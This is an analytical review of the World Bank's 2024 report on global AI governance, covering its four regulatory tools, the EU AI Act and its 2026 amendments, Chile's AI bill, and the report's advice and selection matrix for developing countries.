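# The World Bank's 2024 report "Global Trends in AI Governance: Evolving Country Approaches"

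## What the report is and how it was made

The World Bank published *Global Trends in AI Governance*, by Sharmista Appaya and Jeremy Ng, in December 2024. The 104-page report surveys the laws, principles, standards and supervised trials that countries use to govern artificial intelligence (AI), and what each requires of a government that adopts it. It is mainly for policymakers in developing countries.

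The World Bank provides financing, policy advice and technical assistance to the governments of developing countries, according to ALNAP, a network of humanitarian organisations. Its interest in AI follows from that work. According to the Bank's *Data and AI* page, more than two billion people remain offline, less than one percent of ChatGPT use comes from low-income countries, and the Bank worries that such gaps will widen without deliberate action. Many of the governments it advises will buy AI systems from foreign companies rather than build their own, but they still have to decide what rules to set and how to enforce them with a small staff. *Global Trends in AI Governance* examines which measures such a government can take and how it should choose among them.

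### Authors, dates and standing

Appaya led the Bank's AI business line and headed the team, and Ng worked as a consultant. They prepared the report for the Digital Transformation Vice Presidency, the Bank's department for digital technology. Five people reviewed the draft: David Leslie, director of ethics and responsible innovation research at the Turing Institute in London; David Satola, a lead counsel; Yan Liu, a senior economist; and two specialists, Marelize Gorgens and Nay Constantine. The acknowledgements list an employer outside the Bank only for Leslie, so the review seems to have been largely internal.

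Citations of the report give different dates because the Bank posted it in several places. The repository entry for the World Bank's *Global Trends in AI Governance* (2024) is dated 5 December 2024, which is the date to cite. The World Bank's documents database gives 7 February 2025, the day the report was disclosed there, and the World Bank's web page for the report gives 30 July 2025. *AI Governance Frameworks Driving Innovation, Ethics, And Global Economic Growth* (2026), published in the Egyptian magazine Business Monthly in March 2026, dates the report to December 2025, a year late, so readers may wrongly assume that it covers developments in 2025. EconPapers lists only the World Bank Group as author, so a search for Appaya or Ng can miss the report.

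The report is published under the World Bank's name, but a notice at the front attributes the findings entirely to the authors, and they do not necessarily represent the views of the Bank, its executive directors or its member governments. According to a second notice, the report is not legal, technical or strategic advice. It is therefore too strong to introduce anything in the report with "The World Bank recommends."

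### Terms and contents

Appaya and Ng distinguish governance from regulation. "Governance" means the whole framework of laws, rules, practices and processes for making sure AI is developed and used responsibly. "Regulation" means only the binding part, the legal requirements on those who develop or deploy AI. Governance therefore includes both a company's ethics board and a statute that bans an AI product, but only the statute is regulation.

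"Global Trends in AI Governance" sorts measures for governing AI into four tools. Industry self-governance covers the ethical codes, boards and coalitions that companies set up, such as IBM's AI Ethics Board. Soft law consists of non-binding international agreements, national principles and technical standards. A regulatory sandbox is a temporary, supervised setting in which firms test a product and the regulator learns how its rules work in practice. Hard law means binding rules, whether a new law for AI in every sector, existing laws applied to AI, or rules for one sector or technology. The report calls all four tools "regulatory", which doesn't fit its own definition, since corporate codes and national principles aren't binding. Anyone quoting it on "regulation" therefore needs to check which sense a passage uses.

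The report has seven sections, the first of which is an introduction. Section 2 covers what a country needs before AI is of much use to it: fast internet, devices, data, computing power, trained people and a local network of firms and researchers. Section 3 covers risks and the difficulty of governing them. Section 4, on the four tools, takes up about a third of the pages. Section 5 describes six qualities that good governance should have (proportionate, trustworthy-by-design, human-centric, agile, evidence-based and context-specific), and Section 6 covers the roles of public bodies, companies, civil society and international organisations. Section 7 gives a procedure and a selection matrix for choosing among the tools. A glossary follows, and an annex describes ten countries: Brazil, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, India, Nigeria, Singapore, Rwanda, the United Arab Emirates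 and Estonia.

### A survey by example

For each tool, Appaya and Ng pick some countries or companies that use it, describe what they did, and discuss the benefits and drawbacks. They don't explain how they chose the examples, and they don't score them or measure outcomes. Their material comes from official documents, academic papers, civil society groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and Amnesty International, and law firms that track new rules around the world. Parts of the report rely heavily on law firms. Its account of China's system follows a scheme by Bird & Bird, and its list of Nigerian laws that might apply to AI comes from White & Case. Law firms keep their trackers current, which suits a fast survey, but they write for companies that want to know what the rules require, while a ministry also needs to know whether anyone enforces them.

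The Bank used a different method to study data governance. For the World Development Report 2021, the edition of its flagship annual study devoted to data, Chen (2021), in *Mapping Data Governance Legal Frameworks Around the World*, chose 80 countries for balance across income groups, regions and levels of digital development. Her team sent a 37-question survey to more than 2,000 professionals, mainly lawyers, received about 300 responses and checked them against the legal texts. The team scored each good practice 1 if it was present and 0 if it was absent, with fractions for questions in several parts, and scaled the results from 0 to 100 in seven areas of law. Chen found that countries had adopted 41 percent of the good practices that protect people's data and 47 percent of those that help data circulate.

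The 2024 report gives examples of AI governance measures but seldom indicates how common they are. Its few global counts come from other sources. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counts more than 70 countries with AI policies or initiatives, and Stanford University's AI Index counts 31 that have passed at least one AI-related bill since 2016.

The report can fairly be defended on the ground that Chen's scores depend on prior agreement about what good practice is, and Appaya and Ng deny that any such agreement existed for AI in 2024. They write that it is "too early to definitively say what has worked best", decline to list best practices, and call their guidance "indicative only". (Chen's scores also cover only the laws on the books, not their enforcement.) The publicity is less modest. The World Bank's web page advertises "a practical roadmap for policymakers", and Appaya also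 uses the word "roadmap" in a post on the World Bank's blog, *The AI governance balancing act*. In the report itself, Appaya and Ng prefer "toolbox", which is more accurate.

### Editing errors

The report was published with editing errors, some of which can mislead readers. Three cross-references still read "[x]" instead of a number, one in the box on Chile and two in the annex entry on Estonia. Two boxes are numbered 19, two figures are numbered 7, and one cross-reference points to "Annex 2", although the report has only one annex. The final section directs readers to Section I for the discussion of risks, which is in Section 3, and to Sections III and IV for material that is in Sections 4 and 5. Citations by box or section number can therefore be hard to follow without a page number.

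The selection matrix has a worse fault, because its later rows, which cover sandboxes and all three kinds of hard law, are under the heading "Industry self-governance". An official who turned straight to that page would find a new AI statute classed as corporate self-regulation.

Parts of the text were also out of date when it was published. The box on the European Union's AI Act describes it as a legislative proposal, while the main text on the facing page correctly states that it passed in 2024. Appaya and Ng rely on the interim report of the United Nations' advisory body on AI and describe the final version as expected before the end of 2024. It had come out on 19 September, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). Fifteen pages later, in the same section, they cite American procurement guidance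 from that same September, so someone updated one passage but not the other. The omission matters to the intended readers because the UN body had found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none of seven recent international initiatives on AI governance, and it had proposed a global fund and a training network to help close the gap.

A find-and-replace command seems to have changed "citizen" to "consumer" in much of the report. The report describes Belgium convening a "consumers' panel" of 60 randomly selected people, but the Belgian page it cites is about a citizens' panel. The figure showing the six qualities of good governance has "consumer-centric" where the table explaining them has "human-centric", and the diagram in Section 7 still includes advice that governments consult citizens. The difference matters because citizens have a say in the law, while consumers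 buy products, so the report's frequent references to consumers are a weak basis for an argument.

### Trust as the aim

The report's central idea comes from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2021* (2021), which named a fundamental lack of trust among the barriers that leave much of the value of data untapped. As a remedy, it proposed two kinds of legal instruments, safeguards and enablers. Chen explains that safeguards protect people and organisations against misuse of data, for example through security requirements for firms that process it. Enablers, such as open-data laws, make data easier to use and reuse.

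Chen uses the economics of transaction costs to explain the link between law and trust. People cannot easily check what an unfamiliar online service is or whether it will keep its promises. The law can define a valid electronic signature once, so that nobody has to examine each one. It can also give customers a remedy when the other side cheats. Both reduce the uncertainty that puts people off dealing with strangers, so more people take part.

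Appaya and Ng apply the scheme to AI: safeguards prevent harm, enablers encourage responsible innovation, and together they create the trust that adoption depends on. The case for applying it to AI is weaker than they suggest, because the studies Chen cites concern online commerce. One found, for instance, that eBay shoppers are less likely to buy without government protection. Shoppers can avoid a seller they distrust, but the people in the 2024 report's most serious case had no such choice. The Dutch tax authority used an AI tool to build risk profiles for childcare-benefit fraud, with dual nationality and low income among the warning signs. It wrongly marked tens of thousands of families as fraudsters. Many fell into debt and poverty, and the authorities took more than a thousand children into foster care. Safeguards would have mattered greatly to those families, whether or not safeguards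 increased AI adoption.

"Global Trends in AI Governance" also hedges on the economic half of the claim. It calls the empirical relationship between regulation and innovation "highly unclear", then concludes in the same paragraph that considered and agile regulation is essential for responsible innovation. That conclusion may well be right, but it is an assumption that the survey does not test.

### Fourteen risks, six difficulties and a dilemma

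The Dutch case illustrates bias and discrimination, the first entry in a list of fourteen risks. Other risks to individuals are loss of privacy, decisions that nobody can explain or challenge, physical danger when systems fail, and effects on mental health. The economic risks are job losses, unequal access to the technology, and the use of copyrighted work as training material. Broader risks are misuse for fraud, deepfakes and election interference; cybersecurity weaknesses; energy use and emissions; cultural homogenisation; and conflict, including through autonomous weapons. The remaining entry covers dangers that depend on the setting, such as students retaining less because they rely on a chatbot.

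Appaya and Ng don't rank the fourteen risks or estimate how likely or severe each one is, and a ministry with few staff would need that information. The list has no separate entry for loss of human control over very capable systems. The closest is a mention of "unintended AI behavior" under physical safety.

A second list gives reasons why governments find such risks hard to govern. Technology changes faster than legislation, which specialists call the pacing problem. Governments lack technical staff because companies pay more. Needs also differ by sector, since hospitals worry about diagnostic errors and patient privacy, and banks about fraud. AI systems cross borders, so one country can rarely regulate a system's whole life, and firms may move to wherever the rules are weakest. Supply chains of data, hardware and software are so complex that regulators struggle to trace a fault to its source.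 Finally, rules need to be strict enough to protect the public without overburdening small firms.

The evidence for the difficulties on the list is thin. To show the speed of AI, the report cites the $25.2 billion invested in generative AI in 2023, which is a measure of money rather than speed. To show the shortage of staff, it cites the 0.7 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who go to work for government, a figure from two rich countries. Still, few people would dispute either difficulty. The list also leaves conflicts between the difficulties unresolved. Differences between sectors are a reason for separate rules for hospitals and banks, yet one general-purpose model may serve both, as the report acknowledges. Cross-border systems are a reason for common international rules, yet the report's most frequent advice is to tailor rules to local conditions.

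Early in a technology's adoption, a government cannot foresee which uses and harms will matter. Once it is widespread, the government knows more, but change is harder because firms, agencies and habits have formed around the technology. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. Appaya and Ng think no general solution is possible and offer two principles. One is to govern in steps, revising the rules as evidence comes in. The other is to involve companies, civil society and the public, so that people can see how decisions are made and have reason to trust them.

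Revising AI policy in steps is a good way to deal with limited information. It helps less with control, because a government can only revise what it still has the power to change, and wide consultation does not give it that power. An easily overlooked risk of starting cautiously with voluntary principles is that by the time there is evidence for binding rules, AI systems may be too entrenched for those rules to have much effect.

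## The four regulatory tools

Section 4 of "Global Trends in AI Governance" opens with a table of eight types of measure, grouped under the four regulatory tools, with examples, benefits and risks for each. A shorter version follows.

| Tool | Type of measure | Example | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry self-governance | Company codes and councils | IBM's AI Ethics Board | Can shape products directly, at little public cost | No public oversight; "ethics-washing" |
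| Soft law | International agreements | UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | Bring national policies closer together | Broad principles without specific duties |
| Soft law | National principles | The UK's five principles of 2023 | Cheap, and quick to revise | Unclear in practice |
| Soft law | Technical standards | ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management | Turn principles into working methods | Large companies dominate the drafting |
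| Regulatory sandboxes | Supervised trials | Colombia's privacy sandbox | Show how rules work in practice | Heavy demands on the regulator |
| Hard law | Horizontal AI law | The EU AI Act | Legal certainty and consistent protection | Slow and costly to write and enforce |
| Hard law | Existing laws applied to AI | Data protection law | Uses regulators already in place | Gaps where older laws don't reach |
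| Hard law | Targeted or sectoral rules | New York City's Local Law 144 | Fit the setting closely | Fragmented law that can date quickly |

### Industry self-governance

Some companies govern their own use of AI. Google has its AI Principles, Bosch has ethical guidelines, and Microsoft has the Aether Committee. These measures are meant to let people inside a company raise ethical problems while engineers can still change the product. Self-governance costs the state almost nothing, though the state can encourage it. For example, European data protection guidance from 2017 advises organisations that profile people to set up ethical review boards.

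The drawback of self-governance is that the company writes the rules, interprets them and decides what happens when someone breaks them. Appaya and Ng add that many principles are too vague to settle a real decision, that firms can choose the most permissive set, and that few companies have any. They also warn of "ethics-washing", in which companies advertise ethical commitments that change little. They consider self-governance unsuitable for particularly high-risk uses, such as some in finance and healthcare, and doubt that it will often be enough on its own.

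The report's main example is the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that Amazon, Apple, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft established in 2016. Universities and civil society groups also joined, and the Partnership has produced some useful resources, including a database of AI failures. On 13 October 2020 one member, the digital rights group Access Now, resigned. In its letter, Access Now complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and said it had found no sign that the Partnership had changed the attitude of its member companies. According to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020), Access Now had also concluded that the Partnership was unlikely to support a ban on facial recognition.

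When Access Now joined the Partnership on AI, its statement *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* already called ethical principles "only" a first step, which governments had to match with binding safeguards. Its resignation is one member's account of a large coalition, but it illustrates a general difficulty, which is that a voluntary body cannot overrule members who disagree. On a question like facial recognition, a civil society group can either try to persuade the companies or leave.

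### Soft law

The OECD's AI principles, UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and the UN General Assembly's resolution on AI do not specify what obligations the parties have to each other. They influence companies mainly through national policy. Ministries get a text that many governments have already accepted and, often, advisers from the organisation that issued it.

Chile was one of the first countries to complete UNESCO's readiness assessment, which includes a review of the country's AI landscape, a roadmap drawn up with interested groups, and final policy recommendations. The science ministry held consultations in June and July 2023. The final report had ten recommendations, including an urgent update of the data protection law, sandboxes for critical uses of AI, and purchasing rules that promote ethical principles. In May 2024 the government published a revised national AI policy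 and introduced an AI bill with four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk.

Appaya and Ng present the policy and the bill as results of the assessment, but this is only partly convincing. The ten recommendations call for "adaptive governance" of AI but don't mention levels of risk. The bill's risk levels came from the EU. According to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley*, the Senate itself describes the EU AI Act as the bill's inspiration. UNESCO's process may well explain the timing of Chile's actions, but it explains much less of the bill's content.

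Chile's AI bill is still not law. The Chamber of Deputies approved it and sent it to the Senate, according to CADE's *Chile’s Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate*. After the government changed, the new science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the bill "incongruous" and looked to the United States and Singapore for a model that would attract investment, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). The government promised a rewrite, but it had not arrived by November 2026, when a Senate committee unanimously approved the original bill in principle.

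The rewrite reached Congress on 4 December. *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026) describes a framework law that would require no prior authorisation to develop or use AI and would leave penalties to sectoral and general laws. The original bill would create a supervisory body and allow fines of up to 20,000 of Chile's inflation-linked monthly tax units. Experts who spoke to Corvalán (2026, *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*) warned that the challenge would be to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected.

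National principles are the second type of soft law. The UK's 2023 white paper sets out five: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision. The government kept them out of statute so that it could respond quickly as the technology changed. Appaya and Ng accept such principles as a stopgap while a government waits and learns. In their summary table, they make this conditional on mandatory transparency requirements, because otherwise officials cannot tell whether anyone follows the principles.

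Technical standards are much more detailed than principles. A set of principles might just call for transparency, while standard 7001 from the IEEE, an engineering association, defines levels of transparency that an assessor can measure and test. Such standards are voluntary, but a company may have little choice but to follow one if its product has to work with other companies' products or if customers come to expect certification.

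Legislators can add to the pressure. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that meets the official European standards is presumed to comply with the law. Providers may prove compliance in other ways, though one box in the report wrongly implies that they must use the standards. Because of the presumption, a company in Nairobi or Lima that wants to sell a high-risk system in Europe still has a strong reason to follow standards that its own government probably had no part in writing.

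Most people who write standards are technical staff from industry, usually backed by a few large companies in rich countries. Among the important standards bodies for information technology, only the International Telecommunication Union expressly provides for participation by countries of the Global South. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that the time commitment and opaque procedures also keep civil society groups out. The process is also slow, as an ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication.

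### Hard law

The EU AI Act, the main example of a horizontal AI law, sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans systems that pose unacceptable risk, such as government social scoring and tools that exploit vulnerable people. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Providers must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity before putting these systems on the market. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, mainly have to disclose that they are AI. Most other systems, like spam filters, pose minimal risk and are largely unregulated.

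Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Every developer must supply technical documentation, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also test for dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack.

Appaya and Ng pass on five criticisms of the Act from academics and civil society:

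1. The definition of AI refers to systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which could leave out older rule-based systems. This is a weak objection, because the word "may" makes adaptiveness optional.
2. The Act combines product safety, consumer protection and fundamental rights law in a way that leaves gaps. Member states cannot easily fill them, because in principle they may not add national rules on AI.
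3. Requirements for high-risk systems are vague, such as an "appropriate level of accuracy". Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have to work out what they mean without specific expertise in fundamental rights, and providers do much of the checking themselves.
4. The Act works from lists of uses, so a new kind of system may fall outside them.
5. People affected by AI systems have no enforceable rights under the Act. That was a fair criticism of the European Commission's proposal of 2021. In the Act as passed, Article 85 lets people complain to a regulator and Article 86 entitles them to an explanation of some high-risk decisions.

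The vagueness of the requirements has had the clearest consequences. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens CVs, will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for high-risk systems inside other products from 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one aim was to let companies have the standards and guidelines they need to comply before the rules apply.

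The EU tightened the Act in some areas as well as loosening it. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendments give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a larger role in enforcement and give companies more scope to process personal data when checking for bias.

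Appaya and Ng warn other governments not to "copy and paste" the Act. It was meant to give 27 countries one set of rules, and its risk categories are a political compromise built on existing EU law. The delay adds a practical reason, because a country that copied the high-risk requirements would also need standards to interpret them, and even the EU did not have those in time. Oddly, the report describes Chile's bill, whose four levels closely resemble the Act's, but does not discuss how much Chile copied.

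Even a binding rule can be vague. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI requires countries that join it to keep AI activities compatible with human rights and to provide remedies for violations. But each country can choose whether to apply the treaty to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Amnesty International has also criticised the text for not identifying which AI practices are incompatible with human rights. Canada's 2019 directive on automated decisions is narrower and much more concrete. A federal body must assess the likely impact of such a system before using it, and must notify the people affected and explain decisions to them. The report discusses the directive under horizontal laws, although the directive binds only the federal government.

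A government can also apply existing laws to AI. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop using ChatGPT to process Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI gave users no privacy notice, lacked a legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages to keep out children under 13. The authority lifted the ban about four weeks later, after OpenAI had "addressed or clarified" the issues, but in January 2024 it notified the company of further suspected violations.

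Italy needed no new statute or agency, but the authority could act only because personal data was involved. It would have had little power over a model trained mainly on other kinds of data. Appaya and Ng add that many developing countries lack some of these older laws or the staff to enforce them.

Targeted rules include China's separate regulations for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to obtain an independent bias audit. In late 2023, researchers from the research organisations Data & Society and the Ada Lovelace Institute examined how the law was working.

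An audit protects a job applicant only if the law covers the tool, a competent auditor is available, and the auditor gets the data and measures the right thing. The employer then has to act on the result, and the city has to notice if it doesn't. The researchers found that there was no robust auditing profession, that auditors struggled to get data and had no standard practices, and that enforcement was weak. The law also did too little to make employers stop using biased tools, so an employer could pay for an audit, learn that its tool was biased and keep using it, at least until someone sued under ordinary discrimination law.

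The researchers recommended clearer definitions, standards for auditors, access to data, better measures of risk, a plan for how audits would lead to change, and proper enforcement. On the next page of the report, Appaya and Ng call audits "crucial" and a "powerful tool" without repeating any of these conditions. A ministry would do better to start from the New York findings.

### Regulatory sandboxes

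In a sandbox, a company gets the regulator's advice while it is still developing a product. Financial regulators were the first to use sandboxes widely. Data protection authorities have since tried them for AI.

Colombia's sandbox is for companies that want to build privacy into AI projects from the start. The regulator helps them comply with data protection law and reduce risks, and can then recommend changes to Colombia's rules. The report describes the sandbox as a joint effort by the data protection authority and the Superintendence for Industry and Commerce, but these are the same body. The report does not mention how many companies took part or what anyone learned.

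The EU's sandboxes were still plans in 2024. The Act as passed gave every member state two years from its entry into force to set up at least one, alone or with other states. The sandboxes are mainly meant to help smaller firms test systems before selling them. National authorities must report each year on progress and incidents, and must tell the AI Office if they suspend a test because of a significant risk. The report's third case, a pilot in Brazil, was also too recent to judge.

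There were no results from AI sandboxes, so the best evidence came from finance. *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes*, a 2020 World Bank study with Appaya as first author, found that fintech sandboxes were extremely resource-intensive and could divert regulators' limited staff from other critical work. Sandboxes can also distort competition, because the companies inside get a head start and may appear to have the regulator's approval. Appaya and Ng therefore recommend a sandbox only when a regulator has a question that an experiment could answer.

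This seems to conflict with the report's summary table, which lists as a benefit that sandboxes are "particularly suited" to young AI industries "with limited capacity". The main text partly resolves the conflict, because there the limited capacity is that of companies that cannot meet strict legal duties without help. But the regulator has to provide that help, and in a poor country it may be just as short of staff.

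### Overlaps and doubtful placements

The four tools overlap. The EU's horizontal AI law requires member states to set up sandboxes, and a regulator in any country needs legal authority to relax a rule for sandbox participants. European technical standards are soft law, yet following them brings a legal advantage. Chile's rewritten bill would be a horizontal AI law that leaves punishment to existing laws, so it would fall under two types of hard law.

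Some of the World Bank report's examples seem misclassified. Its summary table lists Singapore's AI Verify as a sandbox, but it is a toolkit, launched as a pilot in May 2022, that runs standard tests on an AI system and produces a report for developers and users. Companies can use it to support claims about their products, so it is much closer to technical standards and certification. Singapore did have a sandbox, a five-year trial of self-driving vehicles that began in 2017, but the World Bank report mentions it under hard law. US restrictions on exports of advanced chips also appear under hard law, as a targeted AI law. Their purpose is to keep the chips from China and other countries, so they offer little guidance to a government that wants to protect its own public from harmful AI.

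The categories overlap because they are based on different criteria. "Self-governance" refers to who makes the rules, "soft" and "hard" to whether the rules are binding, and "sandbox" to how they are tried out. One measure can easily be classified by all three criteria.

Appaya and Ng anticipate the objection, writing that the tools are "not discrete or stand-alone", that they reinforce one another, and that an effective national strategy will probably combine several. This is a good defence of the typology as a menu, since the options on a menu can overlap. UNESCO's *Governing AI* (2026) also gives legislators a menu, with nine approaches to adapt and combine, but arranges them from light-touch to stringent, so that readers can at least see how demanding each one is.

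The defence is less helpful for comparing countries, which is the purpose of the taxonomy in *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025). Knowing that two countries both use "soft law" is of little use if one has published a list of principles and the other gives companies a legal advantage for meeting a standard. A more useful comparison is what happens to a company that ignores the measure. A company that ignores AI Verify faces no consequence, while one that ignores a European standard has to prove some other way that it has obeyed the law.

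## How a government is meant to choose, and the advice to developing countries

To help governments choose among the four tools, Appaya and Ng begin with six qualities that good AI governance should have, which they call dimensions. They then set out a procedure that runs from policy objectives to monitoring and includes a matrix for selecting tools.

### The six dimensions

Appaya and Ng admit that each dimension is hard to achieve:

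- Proportionate governance puts strict requirements on risky activities and light ones on small or harmless ones. Risk is hard to measure, so some regulators use a substitute, such as the computing power that went into training a model. These substitutes can become outdated and may not match the harm a model does.
- Trustworthy-by-design governance encourages developers to build in safeguards from the start and to keep a person involved in decisions. Companies have to be committed to this and often have to spend a lot up front.
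- Human-centric governance puts people's rights and needs first and involves them in making policy. Wide consultation is expensive, and different groups may want conflicting things.
- Agile and adaptive governance changes quickly in response to new evidence. But companies also need stable rules, and it takes effort to coordinate everyone involved.
- Evidence-based governance requires companies to prove that their safety practices work, rather than "mark their own homework". Regulators then have to balance transparency against trade secrets.
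- Context-specific governance assesses an AI system in the place where people use it, because tests of a general model reveal little about a product built on it. There are so many possible settings that regulators need experts from many fields.

The dimensions are sensible, but most create work for the regulator. Consultation can produce results. By 2018, the public had discussed 26 issues on vTaiwan, a platform for drafting Taiwan's digital laws, and more than 80 percent led to government action. But Taiwan is rich and well connected, and a ministry in a country where half the population has no phone would need slower and more expensive methods.

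The evidence-based dimension also includes mandatory reports of serious incidents. A government that relies only on voluntary measures therefore cannot achieve all six.

### From objectives to monitoring

The procedure is a diagram with eleven labelled steps, although its numbers run to 12:

1. Define policy objectives, such as trust, digital inclusion, fundamental rights or local innovation.
2. Decide which objectives have priority, taking account of public opinion and international legal obligations.
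3. Assess the maturity of the AI ecosystem, meaning its infrastructure, companies, skills and research.
4. Assess existing laws and regulators.
5. Work out what the government can spend on new rules and bodies, or on modernising old ones.
6. Identify risks, from the supply chain through to deployment.
7. Select regulatory approaches.
8. Consult citizens and civil society, particularly vulnerable groups.
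9. Consult companies.
10. Coordinate with other countries.
11. Implement the chosen measures and compare the results with the objectives.

The order is not strict. For example, the box on companies advises governments to consult them "early and often", and Appaya and Ng expect governments to keep revising their choices.

A ministry may still not know which tool to select after completing the first six steps. Appaya and Ng list five considerations for that decision: policy priorities, the maturity of the AI ecosystem, the legal framework, public resources, and stakeholders, including companies, academics, civil society and consumers. The selection matrix omits policy priorities because they differ by country, and sets each type of measure against the other four considerations. A condensed version follows.

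| Type of measure | AI ecosystem | Legal framework | Public resources | Stakeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company codes and councils | Robust industry with established companies | None | Few | Trust from industry; little public input |
| International agreements | Any size | None at first | Minimal to join, more to turn into policy | Cooperation between national and international bodies |
| National principles | Any size | None, though new public bodies may be necessary | Vary; high if there are new institutions | Broad engagement |
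| Technical standards | Mature market with technical capacity | None | Vary; high for a new national standards body | Many parties; large companies may dominate |
| Regulatory sandboxes | More developed market with active companies | Power to change companies' obligations | Substantial | High trust in the regulator's discretion |
| Horizontal AI law | Clear gap in regulation | New law | Substantial | Public support; coordination between ministries |
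| Existing laws applied to AI | Established companies used to compliance | Robust existing laws | Enough to update rules and train each regulator | Coordination between agencies; public trust |
| Targeted or sectoral rules | Clear, specific uses of AI | New law | Vary with scope | Engagement with the sector; high trust |

Nothing in the matrix depends on how dangerous an AI system is, even though the procedure includes a step for identifying risks and proportionality is the first of the six dimensions. The matrix therefore gives the same result for a system that recommends films as for one that decides who receives welfare.

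The matrix also has no thresholds for words like "mature" and "robust". The World Bank's *Emerging Global Trends in AI Governance* (2025), a later set of slides, provides some. It groups countries partly by their score on the International Monetary Fund's index of AI preparedness. Countries below 0.40, such as Zambia and Bangladesh, are "nascent"; those from 0.40 to 0.549, such as Kenya and Brazil, are "emerging"; and those from 0.55, such as Malaysia and Chile, are "advanced". The World Bank uses these groups to suggest whether a country should concentrate on small, cheap AI applications or large models, but doesn't connect the groups to the regulatory tools.

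### Who would enforce the rules

A government that chooses binding rules also needs someone to enforce them, and Appaya and Ng compare three options. A new agency could hire AI specialists, but it would be slow and costly to set up and would lack knowledge of particular industries. An existing regulator, such as the one for banking or data protection, already has that knowledge, but it may clash with other regulators over who is responsible, or focus on familiar problems and overlook new ones. The third option is a "competence centre" inside an existing authority, where experts from different fields work together on specific cases. Few countries have tried this, and the experts may be hard to recruit.

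A poor country probably cannot set up a new agency. According to the World Bank's slides, the ministry for information technology usually leads on AI in lower- and middle-income countries, and such ministries tend to favour soft law or a mixture of soft and hard law. This is only a correlation, but the choice of institution may influence the choice of tool before a government uses a matrix to decide.

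### What is different in developing countries

The evidence on developing countries is scattered through the report. Only 49 percent of people in low-income countries own a mobile phone. People without devices have less access to AI and contribute less data, so systems trained on that data may work badly for them.

The IMF estimates that 26 percent of jobs in low-income countries and nearly 40 percent in emerging markets are exposed to AI, compared with 60 percent in advanced economies, where more work is cognitive. AI may replace workers in exposed jobs or make them more productive. Appaya and Ng warn that poorer countries are less equipped to benefit, so they could fall further behind even if they lose fewer jobs.

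"Developing countries" is also a broad category. According to the World Bank, middle-income countries account for half of all ChatGPT traffic and low-income countries for almost none.

These figures may suggest that the poorest countries can wait to address some AI risks, but they can't wait to address the risks from AI that the state itself uses. Someone who has never owned a phone can still lose a benefit because of an algorithm, which is how families in the Dutch childcare scandal lost theirs.

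Where data protection law is missing or unenforced, such a person would also have less protection than a Dutch family. Foreign developers may comply only with the rules of their largest markets, which leaves a small country with little influence over them. And a government that wants foreign investment may face pressure to lower its safeguards.

Appaya and Ng suggest that countries with little AI development begin with good data governance and baseline requirements. The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation That Enables Innovation* (2025) gives examples of what data protection law can achieve. In 2024 a Nigerian regulator fined Meta $220 million for violating local data protection law. Brazil's data protection authority suspended Meta's use of people's posts to train AI until the company agreed to be more transparent and let users opt out. Neither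 country needed an AI law to do this, but both are large markets that Meta would not want to lose, so a small country can't count on the same result.

Governments can also influence companies through public procurement, by setting conditions in the contracts when they buy AI from them. Appaya and Ng reproduce ten World Economic Forum guidelines that advise governments, among other things, to describe the problem rather than prescribe a solution, to insist on accountability, and to keep the supplier involved so that officials learn about the system.

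Appaya and Ng also hope that governments' purchasing power will change how large companies design AI. This is plausible for the United States government, their example, but much less so for a small country with little influence over foreign developers. But even a small buyer can demand access to records or a way for people to appeal, and refuse to buy a system that lacks them.

International coordination would give small countries a say in rules that companies can't easily ignore, and make it harder for companies to seek out the weakest rules. But the UN's advisory body found that many developing countries are left out of it. Regional cooperation may be more realistic. The Tony Blair Institute cites the African Union's continental AI strategy, which urges governments to amend existing laws to deal with AI, and a similar roadmap for the Caribbean.

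Finally, Appaya and Ng warn against copying foreign laws and advise governments to consult the people affected first. Some governments may be tempted to skip this consultation. In early 2025, according to the Tony Blair Institute, Antigua and Barbuda was examining the EU AI Act, intending to introduce similar rules.

### An illustration

Suppose a low-income country has few AI companies, no data protection law and one small telecoms regulator. Its ministry goes through the matrix row by row.

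Company codes are unsuitable because the country has no robust industry to write them. Technical standards are also unsuitable because they are meant for mature markets with technical capacity. The country could easily join an international agreement, which requires no law and few resources. It could also publish national principles, as long as it didn't set up a new institution for them.

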